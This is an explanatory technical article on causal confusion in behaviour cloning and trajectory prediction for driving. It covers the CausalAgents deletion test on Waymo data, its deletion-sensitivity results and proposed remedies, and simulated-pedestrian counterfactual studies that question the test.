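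Wen and colleagues remove information more selectively. They train a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features and the current action, while training the policy to make that prediction fail. Because the second network already has the current action, removing information that the two actions share does not help the policy do this. Combined with an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much information the features may pass on, the method raised the reward from 592 to 1,296 on the walking task and from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper, compared with expert scores of 2,428 and 1,780. On Hopper, a version without the bottleneck had about ten times the error of plain cloning on held-out expert actions, yet it earned more than twice the reward. The method did not significantly improve performance when the inputs were images.

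For images, *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses the expert's gaze. An eye tracker recorded where people looked during 71 minutes of driving in CARLA, and a penalty in training pushes the network's activity towards those parts of the image. Compared with plain cloning, driving scores improved by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones. In Atari games, the average gain was 13%, or 27% when the previous action was printed on the screen. Players have no reason to look at the printed action, so the penalty steers the network away from it. The method isn't designed for the copycat problem, in which the shortcut lies in the sequence of frames.

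Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, attribute causal confusion to the expert's recorded path. Human drivers drift slightly within their lane for reasons the scene doesn't explain, and a network trained to match these movements may link them to irrelevant features. Their training method moves the target path onto the detected lane centreline where the two are close, teaches the network to choose a lane, and penalises plans that overlap with the predicted positions of other road users.

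On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, Huang and colleagues' policy completed 48.64% of routes, compared with 15.00% for VAD, the earlier design on which it builds. Its driving score was 78.08, compared with 42.35 for VAD. A fairer comparison keeps the new architecture and changes only the training. In merging and overtaking scenarios, average success was then 14.89% with imitation alone and 54.17% with the new objectives, while the average distance from the expert's path fell only from 0.87 to 0.77 metres. The gain may not come from reducing causal confusion, because the new objectives also train the policy directly in lane choice and collision avoidance, and Huang and colleagues did not measure how much either version relied on misleading inputs.

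### Is it a causal problem?

Spencer and colleagues argue that causal confusion isn't confounding. In Pearl's notation, confounding would mean that P(action | observation) differs from P(action | do(observation)). They found no true confounder in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, because all the variables are observed. So behavior cloning would recover the expert's policy if it had a flexible enough model and unlimited data covering every situation.

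In the brake light example, the light is still off when a pedestrian steps out and the driver starts to brake. Only a policy that uses the pedestrian is right at that moment, so enough such moments would teach the network to use the pedestrian instead of the light. On this account, the failure comes from limited data or a limited model, and feedback then amplifies it. The resulting gap between the situations the expert encounters and those the policy encounters is a form of covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs after training.

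Spencer and colleagues support this with tests on seven standard control tasks, where plain cloning from 25 demonstrations usually came close to the expert. On Hopper, it scored 3,258 and the expert scored 3,554. They also report that cloning did reasonably well when they repeated earlier experiments, including those of de Haan and colleagues, with stronger optimisation and different networks. They conclude that the benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding errors seen in real driving.

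The two sides disagree less than their terminology suggests. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes causal confusion as a setting in which the policy sees all of the expert's inputs but nobody knows which of them caused the expert's actions. This description already excludes a hidden confounder, so the absence of one is not an objection to it. Both sides also accept that the damage occurs when the policy's own actions change its inputs, and both use more than the recordings to address it. De Haan and colleagues run policies or query the expert. Spencer and colleagues use a simulator to find which situations the policy reaches, then give the expert's recordings of similar situations more weight in training.

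The inertia results are consistent with the limited-data explanation, even though ten times as much data made some policies worse. The explanation requires data that cover every situation, and 100 hours of data from one town do not.

Spencer and colleagues concede that cloning can fail even with unlimited data if something unobserved affects both the input and the expert's action. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, develops methods for cases where the expert acts partly on information missing from the recording. This often happens in real driving data. If the driver saw a pedestrian whom the camera missed, the car's recent braking is evidence that it should keep braking, and a policy that ignores the braking loses that information.

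A theorem about robot control gives a case in which copying is part of the exact solution. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, leave a robot's existing model unchanged and train a small network to correct it. When a human operator takes over, the correction to be learned is the operator's action minus the model's action:

$$\Delta^{*}=a_{h}-a_{b}$$

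If the small network also receives the model's action *a<sub>b</sub>* as an input, it can produce the second term by copying that input with its sign reversed. It then has to learn the operator's whole action *a<sub>h</sub>* from the images. For example, if the model would move the arm 5 millimetres and the operator moves it 7, the network has to learn the 7 and subtract 5, although it only needed to learn a correction of 2. Guo and colleagues prove that this task is equivalent to behavioural cloning from the same inputs, however much data there is. They therefore withhold the model's action from the small network. With this change, two hours of human data raised the success rate on a real socket-insertion task from the original model's 10.0% to 53.3%.

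The theorem does not settle the dispute about driving. Guo and colleagues distinguish their case from the inertia and copycat problems, where the copied input predicts the expert's action but is not a term in it. Even in their case, a network that solved the cloning task perfectly would reproduce the operator's actions. Their actual network performs badly because it is small and has only a handful of takeovers to learn from. Spencer and colleagues give a similar explanation.

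### How dependence on another road user differs

Return to car R, which has no influence on car Y but helps a predictor forecast it. The predictor's output does not move R, and at the next moment the predictor receives the positions that R and Y actually reached. There is no previous action of its own to copy, and a bad forecast does not corrupt the next input. (Feedback returns when a planner acts on the forecast and other drivers respond.)

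This dependence is also easier to detect. A copycat policy performs well on recordings but fails when it drives. Comparing a predictor's forecasts for a recorded scene with and without R reveals its reliance on R, which also raises the open-loop error in scenes where R and Y behave differently.

The graph search is harder to transfer to prediction. With 32 surrounding agents, there are about 4.3 billion possible graphs for a single target. The regression avoids trying them all, but it assumes that each input has the same role throughout the task, whereas the cars around Y change from one junction to the next. A predictor also doesn't drive, so it earns no driving reward that could reveal a bad graph. Accuracy on recordings can't replace that reward, because it can be higher with R included at a traffic light, just as it is higher with the dashboard brake light included.

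## Testing predictors by deleting non-causal agents

A direct way to test whether a predictor depends on non-causal agents is to delete them from a recorded scene and run the predictor again. If those agents had no effect on the target, its recorded path is still the right answer for the altered scene. Roelofs and colleagues at Google and Waymo used this idea in CausalAgents, the first robustness test for trajectory predictors to rely on human labels of which agents matter. They published it in 2022 and presented it at ICRA, a robotics conference, in 2024. Their results cover models from the start of this line of research. Researchers have since run the test on newer models and adapted it to other tasks. For example, *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) uses the labels and a similar score to evaluate learned traffic simulators.

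### Who counts as causal

The labels cover the validation part of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Predictors work on 9.1-second windows, but the labellers watched the full 20-second segments that contain them. They could scroll through a 3D view of the scene or the recording car's camera images, and had to list every car, cyclist and pedestrian that was causal for the recording car at any point. The cameras show the scene only from that car's position, so the labels and all the results below concern forecasts for that car alone.

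According to the labelling instructions, an agent is causal if its presence "would modify or influence human driver behavior in any way". This includes an agent whose likely actions make a driver act differently. Labellers who were unsure had to include the agent. Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counts as causal if any one of them chose it.

This generous rule guards against the test's most damaging mistake, which is deleting an agent that affected the car. If the labellers miss an agent that made the car brake, deleting it changes the correct prediction, and the test then penalises a model for responding correctly. An agent that they label as causal unnecessarily stays in the scene.

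Even under this rule, only 13% of agents are causal on average, and in 93% of scenes the share is below 30%. Causal agents are on average 28.4 metres from the recording car, compared with 49.4 metres for all agents. Cyclists are the most likely to be causal, followed by vehicles and then pedestrians. Roelofs and colleagues suggest this is because cyclists usually share the road with the car, while many vehicles are parked and many pedestrians are on the sidewalk.

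All five labellers agreed on most of the causal agents, but 24% of them received only one vote. Requiring at least two votes would therefore reduce the share of agents labelled causal from 13% to roughly 10%.

The rule also labels some agents causal even though they had no effect on the recorded path. For example, a driver may watch a cyclist closely without having to slow down or steer around them. An agent that mattered only in the first few seconds of a segment also keeps its label in a window taken from the end, when it may be far behind the car.

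The labels may also omit an agent that did affect the car, for example if the self-driving software braked for something a person would have ignored. The labellers had to judge what would influence a human driver, but according to Waymo's *Motion*, the page that documents the dataset, the recordings mix manual and autonomous driving without marking which is which.

### Four deletions and a score

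Each agent's track has a flag at every time step showing whether the measurement is valid. Roelofs and colleagues deleted an agent by setting all its flags to "invalid", after checking that each model completely ignores such agents.

The main deletion Roelofs and colleagues use, RemoveNoncausal, removes all non-causal agents, on average 87% of the agents in the scene. The milder RemoveNoncausalEqual removes only as many non-causal agents, chosen at random, as the scene has causal ones. They recommend both as benchmarks for other researchers.

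The other two deletions serve as checks. RemoveCausal deletes all the causal agents, which should change a good model's forecast. RemoveStatic deletes agents that move less than 0.1 metres in 9.1 seconds, such as parked cars. Some static agents are causal, but identifying static agents requires no human labels.

Rahimi and colleagues object that the labels miss indirect influence, and that people judged agents individually whereas the test deletes them as a group.

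The main score is deletion sensitivity, the average absolute change in minADE over *n* scenes:

$$\text{Abs}(\Delta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\text{minADE}_i^{\text{after}}-\text{minADE}_i^{\text{before}}\right|$$

Each minADE is calculated from the model's six candidate paths and averaged over forecasts of 3, 5 and 8 seconds. Dividing the sensitivity by the model's average minADE before the deletion gives a percentage.

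The absolute value matters because deleting agents makes some forecasts better and others worse. In this made-up example with three scenes, the changes largely cancel out in the average error:

| Scene | minADE before (m) | minADE after (m) | Change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.417 | +0.017 | 0.15 |

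Deleting the non-causal agents raises the average error by only 4%, from 0.40 to 0.417 metres. But the error in each scene rises or falls by an average of 0.15 metres, so the deletion sensitivity is 37.5% of the original average error.

A predictor with a low score is not necessarily good. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that a model ignoring all surrounding agents would get a perfect score, since deleting any of them could not change its forecast.

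### What happened to the forecasts

Roelofs and colleagues tested three model designs on about 38,000 labelled examples. MultiPath++ uses LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. SceneTransformer and Pathformer, which Ahmadi and colleagues list as Wayformer, use attention. All three learned to forecast only the recording car. Other versions of MultiPath++ and SceneTransformer learned to forecast all agents, but were still scored only on their forecasts for the recording car.

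The table shows the effect of deleting all non-causal agents.

| Model | Trained to forecast | minADE before (m) | minADE after (m) | Deletion sensitivity (m) | Share of minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | Recording car | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | Recording car | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Pathformer | Recording car | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |
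| MultiPath++ | All agents | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| SceneTransformer, joint | All agents | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.170 | 34.5% |
| SceneTransformer, marginal | All agents | 0.305 | 0.328 | 0.081 | 26.6% |

Average minADE rises by only 2 to 8%, while deletion sensitivity ranges from 25 to 38%. As in the three-scene example, most of the change cancels out in the average.

For the MultiPath++ model trained on the recording car, the published figures show a mean net increase in error of 0.019 metres per scene and a mean absolute change of 0.141 metres. Increases in error therefore account for 0.080 metres of the absolute change, and decreases for 0.061. The error fell in 43.0% of scenes, by an average of about 0.14 metres, and rose by almost the same average amount in the others.

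If a forecast improves after agents are deleted, those agents had made it less accurate in that scene. This doesn't prove that using them was a mistake, because agents can be useful evidence overall and still mislead in some scenes, like car R at the traffic light. The slight rise in average error after deletion suggests that the non-causal agents helped MultiPath++ a little on balance, although the model may also predict poorly in scenes where agents have been removed.

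The models' ranking depends on the measure. MultiPath++ trained on all agents had the highest sensitivity in metres but the lowest as a percentage, because its original error was so large. SceneTransformer trained on the recording car had the lowest error and the lowest sensitivity in metres. SceneTransformer's joint version was less stable than its marginal one, and Roelofs and colleagues suspect that forecasting all agents together makes a model attend more to non-causal ones.

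The gap between the effects of deleting causal and non-causal agents is much wider in newer models. Jost and colleagues found in 2026 that deleting non-causal agents changed the error of MTR, a Transformer-based predictor, by 12.7%, while deleting causal agents changed it by 61.7%.

### How many agents, and which ones

In the 2022 tests, by contrast, deleting the causal agents had little more effect than deleting the non-causal ones. The second column of this table gives the average sensitivity of all six models, and the last column gives the share of scenes in which the error of MultiPath++, trained on the recording car, went down.

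| Deleted agents | Average sensitivity (m) | Scenes that improved |
|---|---|---|
| All causal | 0.145 | 42.7% |
| All non-causal | 0.131 | 43.0% |
| Equal number of non-causal | 0.051 | 49.6% |
| All static | 0.089 | 51.0% |

The similar values in the first two rows are misleading because most scenes have many more non-causal agents than causal ones. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers of each, the change was 0.051 metres for non-causal agents and 0.145 metres for causal ones, so the models did distinguish between the two groups to some extent.

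Part of that difference may come from distance, because causal agents tend to be closer to the recording car, and most of the models' predictions changed less when the deleted agents were farther away. The randomly chosen non-causal agents match the causal agents in number but not in distance, so a model that gave more weight to nearby agents would show a similar gap.

Results from deleting causal agents are also harder to interpret, because the deletion can change the correct forecast. If a car stopped for a pedestrian, the recorded path does not show what the car would have done without the pedestrian. Once the pedestrian is deleted, a good model should forecast that the car drives on, so its measured error should rise. Yet in 42.7% of scenes, deleting the causal agents moved the forecast closer to the recorded path, which Roelofs and colleagues found surprising. The conservative labels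 may partly explain this, since many agents labeled causal may not have affected the path in that time window.

Small random changes to a forecast would bring it closer to the true path about half the time. Deleting static agents, or equal numbers of non-causal agents, improved forecasts at very close to that rate, so many of these improvements could be little more than noise.

In most scenes, minADE changed by less than 0.1 metres. But all the deletions also produced a long tail of scenes where it changed by more than a metre, and in a few it changed by as much as 8 metres. In one scene, the recording car turns right. With the non-causal agents deleted, none of SceneTransformer's six predicted paths included the turn, and minADE was 4.17 metres. An error of this size could matter to a planner, whereas a change of a few centimetres probably wouldn't.

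Sensitivity also increased with the share of agents deleted and with the speed of the recording car. A faster car covers more ground in eight seconds, so speed would have this effect even if the model's errors stayed proportional to the distance travelled. Pathformer was the most stable model when all the deleted agents were far away. The SceneTransformer models tended to be more sensitive to distant agents, perhaps because they represent the whole scene in a shared coordinate system, where distant agents have large coordinate values.

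### Comparing whole sets of paths

Deletion sensitivity depends only on the candidate closest to the recorded path, so minADE may not change even if a deletion replaces the other five candidates. The recorded path is also only one of several reasonable paths the driver could have taken, so a forecast can move away from it and still be reasonable.

Roelofs and colleagues therefore added a score that doesn't use the recorded path. They draw the six paths predicted before the deletion and the six predicted after it on a grid of half-metre squares. The score is the number of squares that both sets cross, divided by the number that at least one set crosses. If each set crosses 200 squares and they have 150 in common, the score is 150 / 250, or 0.6. The score ranges from 0, when the sets have no squares in common, to 1, when they cross exactly the same squares.

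For the three models trained on the recording car, deleting as many non-causal agents as there were causal ones changed the predicted paths least. Deleting all the causal agents or all the non-causal agents changed them much more. The instability therefore doesn't come only from measuring predictions against a single recorded path.

This score doesn't account for the probability of each path, so a model could move 90% of its probability from a left turn to driving straight on and still score 1. It also doesn't account for speed, so two forecasts that follow the same path at different speeds count as identical.

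Roelofs and colleagues found that deleting the non-causal agents lowered all six models' mean average precision, a benchmark score that takes a model's confidence into account. The score for MultiPath++ trained on the recording car fell from 0.554 to 0.524.

### Why the forecasts change

Roelofs and colleagues offer four explanations, which they present as hypotheses with some initial evidence. More than one may be true.

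The first is overfitting to chance patterns in the training scenes. They report that models became more sensitive to deletions once overfitting began. They trained MultiPath++ for a million steps, although its error on validation scenes began to rise after 210,000, and compared the model at these two stages on the same scene with its non-causal agents deleted. After a million steps, the most probable predicted path slowed down unnecessarily, even though the road was emptier. A single scene is weak evidence, but the effect of larger training sets, described below, also supports this explanation.

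Deletion also produces unusually empty scenes, which may be rare in the model's training data. As evidence that this affects the results, Roelofs and colleagues cite the finding that sensitivity increases as they delete more agents. But a model that depended a little on each non-causal agent would show the same pattern, because deleting more agents would remove more of the information it used. If empty scenes are the problem, a model could do badly on this test and still perform well in ordinary traffic.

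The models may also use other cars as a substitute for the map. A line of moving or parked cars indicates where the road is, even to a model that also receives a detailed map. In one example, deleting the non-causal agents made MultiPath++ forecast right turns in the middle of a straight road. In another, SceneTransformer predicted a right turn that was much too wide, possibly because the stationary cars on the crossing road had been deleted. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

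The last explanation is that a slight change in the input can switch which manoeuvres the candidate paths cover. A model with six paths may use several of them for the same manoeuvre at different speeds and leave out another manoeuvre entirely. Training does not guarantee that the six cover all the likely options. Suppose the closest path is a left turn with an error of 0.5 metres, and the next closest goes straight on with an error of 4 metres. If a deletion removes the left turn from the set, minADE rises by 3.5 metres.

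Roelofs and colleagues found that some of the largest failures were of this kind, which makes it a plausible source of the long tail. The switch can also improve a prediction. In one scene, SceneTransformer did not predict that the car would drive forward, perhaps because of a non-causal agent in front of it. After all the non-causal agents were deleted, the model's predictions included the correct path.

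### Changing the training

If predictors depend too much on non-causal agents, training them on scenes with some of those agents removed might help. Labeling the causal agents in the whole training set would be expensive, so Roelofs and colleagues first tried two methods that need no labels. One randomly drops context agents, which are agents the benchmark doesn't require predictors to forecast. The other drops only static context agents, which are less likely to be causal. Both methods dropped each eligible agent with a probability of 10%, which worked better than 50% or 80%.

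The results are for MultiPath++ trained on all agents, after deleting all non-causal agents in the test.

| Training | minADE before (m) | Deletion sensitivity (m) | Share of minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.900 | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| Dropping context agents | 0.948 | 0.209 | 22.0% |
| Dropping static context agents | 0.819 | 0.183 | 22.3% |

Dropping static agents reduced sensitivity by 19% and made the model 9% more accurate on unaltered scenes. Dropping context agents of any kind made the model more stable but less accurate, perhaps because it sometimes removed agents that the target was reacting to. Sensitivity as a share of the error was about the same for both methods, so the advantage of dropping static agents is mainly better accuracy.

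Roelofs and colleagues then used the human labels directly, moving about 30,000 labelled scenes, some 70% of the validation set, into the training data and keeping the rest for testing. They trained one MultiPath++ model on the enlarged dataset unchanged. For the other, they randomly dropped non-causal agents wherever labels were available, again with a probability of 10%. Sensitivity fell from 0.150 to 0.138 metres, and minADE from 0.395 to 0.373. Sensitivity as a share of minADE fell very slightly, from 38.0% to 37.0%.

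The labels may still be useful for training despite the small gain. Waymo's original training set is almost five times the size of its validation set, so most of the scenes had no labels. The experiment also used a different version of MultiPath++ from the one in the table, so the two sets of results don't show whether dropping labelled agents works better than dropping static ones.

More training data had a larger effect. Roelofs and colleagues trained MultiPath++ on different shares of the original training set, averaging the results over three random samples for each share smaller than the full set.

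| Share of training data | minADE before (m) | Deletion sensitivity (m) | Share of minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.222 | 0.448 | 37.0% |
| 20% | 1.039 | 0.386 | 37.2% |
| 50% | 0.947 | 0.266 | 28.0% |
| 80% | 0.901 | 0.236 | 26.2% |
| 100% | 0.900 | 0.226 | 25.1% |

Increasing the data from 10% to 100% halved the sensitivity but reduced the error by only about a quarter, which fits the overfitting explanation. Most of the improvement came between 20% and 50%, and the last fifth of the data reduced sensitivity by just 0.01 metres.

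## What simulated counterfactuals show about the deletion test

The 25 to 38% changes that Roelofs and colleagues measured are a fault in the models only if the deleted agents, taken together, had no effect on the recording car. In a 2023 paper, revised in June 2025, Rahimi and colleagues doubt that those agents had no effect. They argue that the benchmark greatly overstates the problem, and that a worse weakness of predictors is reacting too little to agents that do matter. To test this, they needed scenes they could rerun with one agent missing, so they simulated pedestrians.

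### Missed chains and joint effects

Rahimi and colleagues object that the labels can miss indirect influence, which they say is common in crowded scenes and hard for people to spot. In their example, a cyclist affects a car's decision only through a bus. The labellers did not have to trace such chains, so they would mark the bus as causal but not the cyclist, who would then be deleted.

The damage is probably limited, because deleting the cyclist from a recording does not change the bus's track. If the bus has already slowed for the cyclist, the predictor still receives the slower track but loses a clue to what the bus will do next.

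The other objection is that people judged agents one by one, whereas the test deletes them together. It is easiest to follow with the causal effect that Rahimi and colleagues use, written for a group of agents *R*:

$$\mathcal{E}_R=\lVert y_\varnothing-y_R\rVert$$

Here *y*<sub>∅</sub> is the target's path in the full scene, *y<sub>R</sub>* is its path without the group, and the bars stand for the average distance between the two paths. The table applies this, with made-up distances, to the two pedestrians standing side by side in front of a car.

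| Pedestrians present | Distance the car has covered after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds (m) | Effect of the removal (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4, 6, 6, 6 | – |
| Either one alone | 4, 6, 6, 6 | 0 |
| Neither | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 7 |

Each pedestrian is non-causal when considered alone, so a test that deletes all non-causal agents deletes both. A perfect predictor would then forecast that the car drives on. But the test compares forecasts with the recorded path, on which the car stopped, so the perfect predictor's error rises from 0 to 7 metres. A predictor that forecast the car waiting in front of an empty lane would look perfectly robust.

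In the simulated scenes, removing two or more neighbours that were each non-causal on their own often did change the target's path. However, a computer had classified those neighbours by removing them one at a time. Roelofs and colleagues raised the case of the two pedestrians themselves, and chose human labellers partly to avoid this problem. A person who sees two pedestrians in front of a car will surely mark both as causal, even though the instructions also call an agent non-causal if the driver "would drive the same regardless of whether the agent is there".

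The objection is stronger for weak influences that add up. A driver may slow down slightly beside a crowded pavement even though no single pedestrian there would make a difference, and the five labellers might not mark any of them.

### Running a scene again without one pedestrian

The simulator uses Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), a set of rules for moving many agents without collisions. Each simulated pedestrian has a goal and a preferred velocity towards it. At every step, ORCA calculates for each pair of pedestrians the smallest change in their relative velocity that would keep them from colliding within a set time. Each pedestrian takes on half of that change. For example, if two people walk straight at each other and a sideways change of 0.4 metres per second would be enough, each moves aside at 0.2 metres per second. Every neighbour rules out some velocities, and the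 pedestrian takes the permitted velocity closest to the preferred one.

Because the simulation's rules contain no randomness, rerunning a scene without one pedestrian gives that pedestrian's true effect, including any indirect effect through other road users.

Rahimi and colleagues changed the simulator so that pedestrians react only to neighbours who are close by and within a 210-degree field of view, with some memory of those they saw recently. They also made some pedestrians follow others, because followers tend to influence the target indirectly or not at all. They label a neighbour non-causal if its effect is below 0.02 and causal if its effect is above 0.1, and leave those in between unlabelled. A causal neighbour is direct if the target could see it at any step, and indirect otherwise. A causal neighbour whom the target glimpses once therefore counts as direct, even if it affects the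 target almost entirely through other people.

The dataset has 20,000 training scenes and 2,000 test scenes, with about 12 pedestrians per scene. An average scene contains 8.35 direct causal neighbours, 0.48 indirect ones and 1.31 non-causal ones. About 87% of the labelled neighbours are therefore causal, directly or indirectly, compared with 13% of agents in Waymo's scenes.

### Average causal error

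With the true effects available, Rahimi and colleagues could check whether a predictor reacts to each removal by the right amount. Their average causal error for a scene with *K* neighbours is

$$\text{ACE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big|\,\lVert\hat y_\varnothing-\hat y_i\rVert-\mathcal{E}_i\,\Big|$$

The first term is how far the forecast moves when neighbour *i* is removed from the input, and *ℰ<sub>i</sub>* is how far the true path moves. If the true path moves by 0.8 and the forecast by 0.3, the error is 0.5. If the true path does not move and the forecast moves by 0.03, the error is 0.03. The error doesn't depend on direction, so a forecast that shifts 0.8 to the left when the pedestrian would have gone 0.8 to the right has zero causal error.

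They trained six predictors on the simulated scenes. Each model received 8 past steps and forecast a single path for the next 12, since the simulator is deterministic and each scene has only one possible future. The table lists the models from most to least accurate, with the average distance between the forecast and true paths (ADE) in the second column.

| Model | ADE | Causal error, non-causal neighbours | Causal error, direct | Causal error, indirect |
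|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.237 | 0.031 | 0.723 | 0.724 |
| 2 | 0.255 | 0.045 | 0.595 | 0.616 |
| 3 | 0.307 | 0.049 | 0.330 | 0.354 |
| 4 | 0.312 | 0.024 | 0.479 | 0.568 |
| 5 | 0.314 | 0.031 | 0.463 | 0.523 |
| 6 | 0.329 | 0.027 | 0.532 | 0.614 |

Errors on direct causal neighbours are 7 to 23 times as large as errors on non-causal ones, and errors on indirect neighbours are slightly larger than on direct ones. A plot of estimated against true effects for AutoBots, a Transformer-based model, shows that most of its errors are underestimates, with the worst ones for indirect neighbours. A model's accuracy is not a reliable guide to these errors, since the most accurate model has the largest errors on causal neighbours.

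Rahimi and colleagues conclude that recent models are already partially robust to the removal of non-causal agents, but the evidence for this is weaker than the large ratios make it seem. A non-causal neighbour has a true effect below 0.02 by definition, so a predictor that ignored all other agents would have an error below 0.02 when one was removed, and all six models did worse. Their errors from removing a single non-causal neighbour were also 8 to 18% of their ADE.

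The finding that models underreact to causal neighbours is better supported, at least inside the simulator, because the researchers measured the neighbours' effects directly. A group-deletion test on recordings could not have detected this underreaction, since no recording shows how far the target's path would have moved without those neighbours.

### Training a model on measured effects

Rahimi and colleagues also used the measured effects for training. Their method compares the model's internal representation of the full scene with its representation of the scene without neighbour *i*. A small network reduces the two to short vectors *p*<sub>∅</sub> and *p<sub>i</sub>*, and the distance between them is

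$$d_i=1-\frac{p_\varnothing^{\top}p_i}{\lVert p_\varnothing\rVert\,\lVert p_i\rVert}$$

The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and grows as the angle between them increases. Removing a neighbour with a larger effect should produce a larger distance.

One version, the contrastive loss, needs only yes-or-no labels. It takes a causal neighbour *c* and compares its distance with those of the non-causal neighbours *k*:

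$$L_{\text{contrast}}=-\log\frac{e^{d_c/\tau}}{e^{d_c/\tau}+\sum_k e^{d_k/\tau}}$$

With one non-causal neighbour and equal distances, the loss is 0.69. If the causal neighbour's distance is 0.3 larger and the setting *τ* is 0.1, the loss falls to 0.05. The loss treats a neighbour that makes the target step slightly aside the same as one that makes it stop, so it tends to push all causal neighbours equally far away.

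The ranking loss uses the size of the effects. It takes two neighbours, of which *j* has the larger effect, and applies a penalty unless *d<sub>j</sub>* exceeds *d<sub>i</sub>* by a small margin *m*:

$$L_{\text{ranking}}=\max(0,\;d_i-d_j+m)$$

The ranking loss uses a margin of 0.001. Suppose the true effects are 0.2 for neighbour *i* and 0.8 for neighbour *j*, but their distances are 0.010 and 0.004. The loss is then 0.007, because the neighbour with the smaller effect has moved the representation more. It falls to zero once *j*'s distance is at least 0.001 larger than *i*'s. The loss only requires the correct order in the internal representation, so a model could reduce it to zero and still forecast too weak a reaction.

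Both losses reduced AutoBots' causal error after ten more passes through the training data. The ranking loss did best for both weak and strong effects, and it also did better than randomly dropping non-causal agents during training, the remedy from CausalAgents. In test scenes with more than twice as many people, or set in a narrow street instead of an open area, the model trained with the ranking loss generally made the most accurate forecasts. Considerable causal errors remained, and Rahimi and colleagues think labels alone are unlikely to teach a model to follow chains of influence.

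### From simulated to real pedestrians

Measured effects don't exist for real people. Rahimi and colleagues therefore trained one model on two tasks at once, predicting real paths and respecting the effects measured in simulation:

$$L=L_{\text{pred}}^{\text{real}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{causal}}^{\text{sim}}$$

*α* sets the weight of the simulated task. The method assumes that habits such as avoiding collisions are similar enough in simulated and real traffic that what the model learns in simulation about which road users matter will transfer.

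The table gives the ADE of AutoBots in metres, averaged over the five subsets of ETH-UCY, a standard collection of pedestrian recordings. The share of real training data varied, but the simulated data were the same throughout.

| Training | 25% of real data | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real paths only | 0.539 | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| Real and simulated paths mixed | 0.542 | 0.523 | 0.507 |
| Mixed, with non-causal agents dropped at random | 0.539 | 0.523 | 0.508 |
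| Contrastive loss | 0.532 | 0.520 | 0.509 |
| Ranking loss | 0.516 | 0.499 | 0.494 |

With a quarter of the real data, the ranking loss did as well as ordinary training with all of it. Its gain at each data size was 4 to 5%. Adding simulated paths to the training data helped much less, and made results slightly worse with 25% of the real data, so the benefit doesn't come just from having more examples. The contrastive loss used the same simulator but did little better than adding simulated paths, which suggests that the useful information is the size of the effects.

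The ranking loss lowered ADE from 0.562 to 0.544 metres on recordings of NBA players going for rebounds, while mixing in simulated paths raised it to 0.567. The transfer is more impressive because the simulator, ORCA, is a poor model of real pedestrians, with an average error of 1.28 metres when used as a predictor on ETH-UCY.

A further test used another model and recordings from a mobile robot. The ranking loss cut the error by 10%, from 0.379 to 0.342 metres, when the model gave one path, but by only 3% when it could give five. Driving predictors usually give six, so the method may help them little. Nobody has measured the true effects in any of these recordings, so better forecasts do not prove that the model has become better at identifying who influences whom.

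### Whether the two findings conflict

The two groups measured different things.

| | Roelofs and colleagues | Rahimi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Recorded traffic | Simulated pedestrians |
| Basis for calling an agent non-causal | No labeller out of five marked it | The target's path barely changes without it |
| Agents deleted at once | All non-causal ones, or as many as there are causal ones | One |
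| Score | Change in the distance from the recorded path to the closest of six forecasts | Movement of the single forecast, compared with the true effect |

Both results can be true, because a forecast may change only a little for each bystander removed and still change a lot when dozens are removed. The milder deletion in CausalAgents is consistent with this. It changed the error of the six models by 8 to 16%, while deleting all bystanders changed it by 25 to 38%.

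Joint influence can't account for everything Roelofs and colleagues saw, though. If deleting a group changes what the driver should do, a good predictor should move away from the recorded path, and its measured error should rise. Yet for MultiPath++, decreases in error account for more than 40% of the average change. Joint influence also doesn't explain why a model began to forecast right turns in the middle of a straight road.

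Bystanders are also easier to ignore in the simulation than in real traffic. The simulated pedestrians respond only to their own goals and to the people they can see. No traffic lights make two of them move alike, and they see no indicators that are hidden from the predictor. The simulation therefore lacks much of what makes a non-causal car useful evidence in real traffic, and a model trained on thousands of such scenes would gain little by learning the dependence. Low errors on non-causal pedestrians show that predictors can learn to disregard them under these conditions, but not that predictors trained on Waymo's recordings have done so.

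Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge some of the limits. The restricted field of view can make ORCA's pedestrians move unnaturally, and removing one agent at a time leaves out the group effects their objection depends on. Their criticism is a good reason not to count the whole 25 to 38% as spurious dependence. How much to subtract is still unknown, because finding out would require re-running the Waymo scenes.

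### Later tests, including some with vehicles

Researchers have continued to delete non-causal agents as a group. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) set aside the 15% of its Waymo scenes with the most non-causal agents, trained four predictors on the rest, and tested them on the crowded scenes with all the non-causal agents deleted. The models' minADE was 23 to 35% higher than on ordinary validation scenes. A simple predictor that receives neither the map nor any other agents, and so can't be affected by the deletion, also did 6% worse, so the crowded scenes must differ in other ways too. Weak influences also have the most chance to add up in crowded scenes, so the objection about joint effects applies especially strongly to this test.

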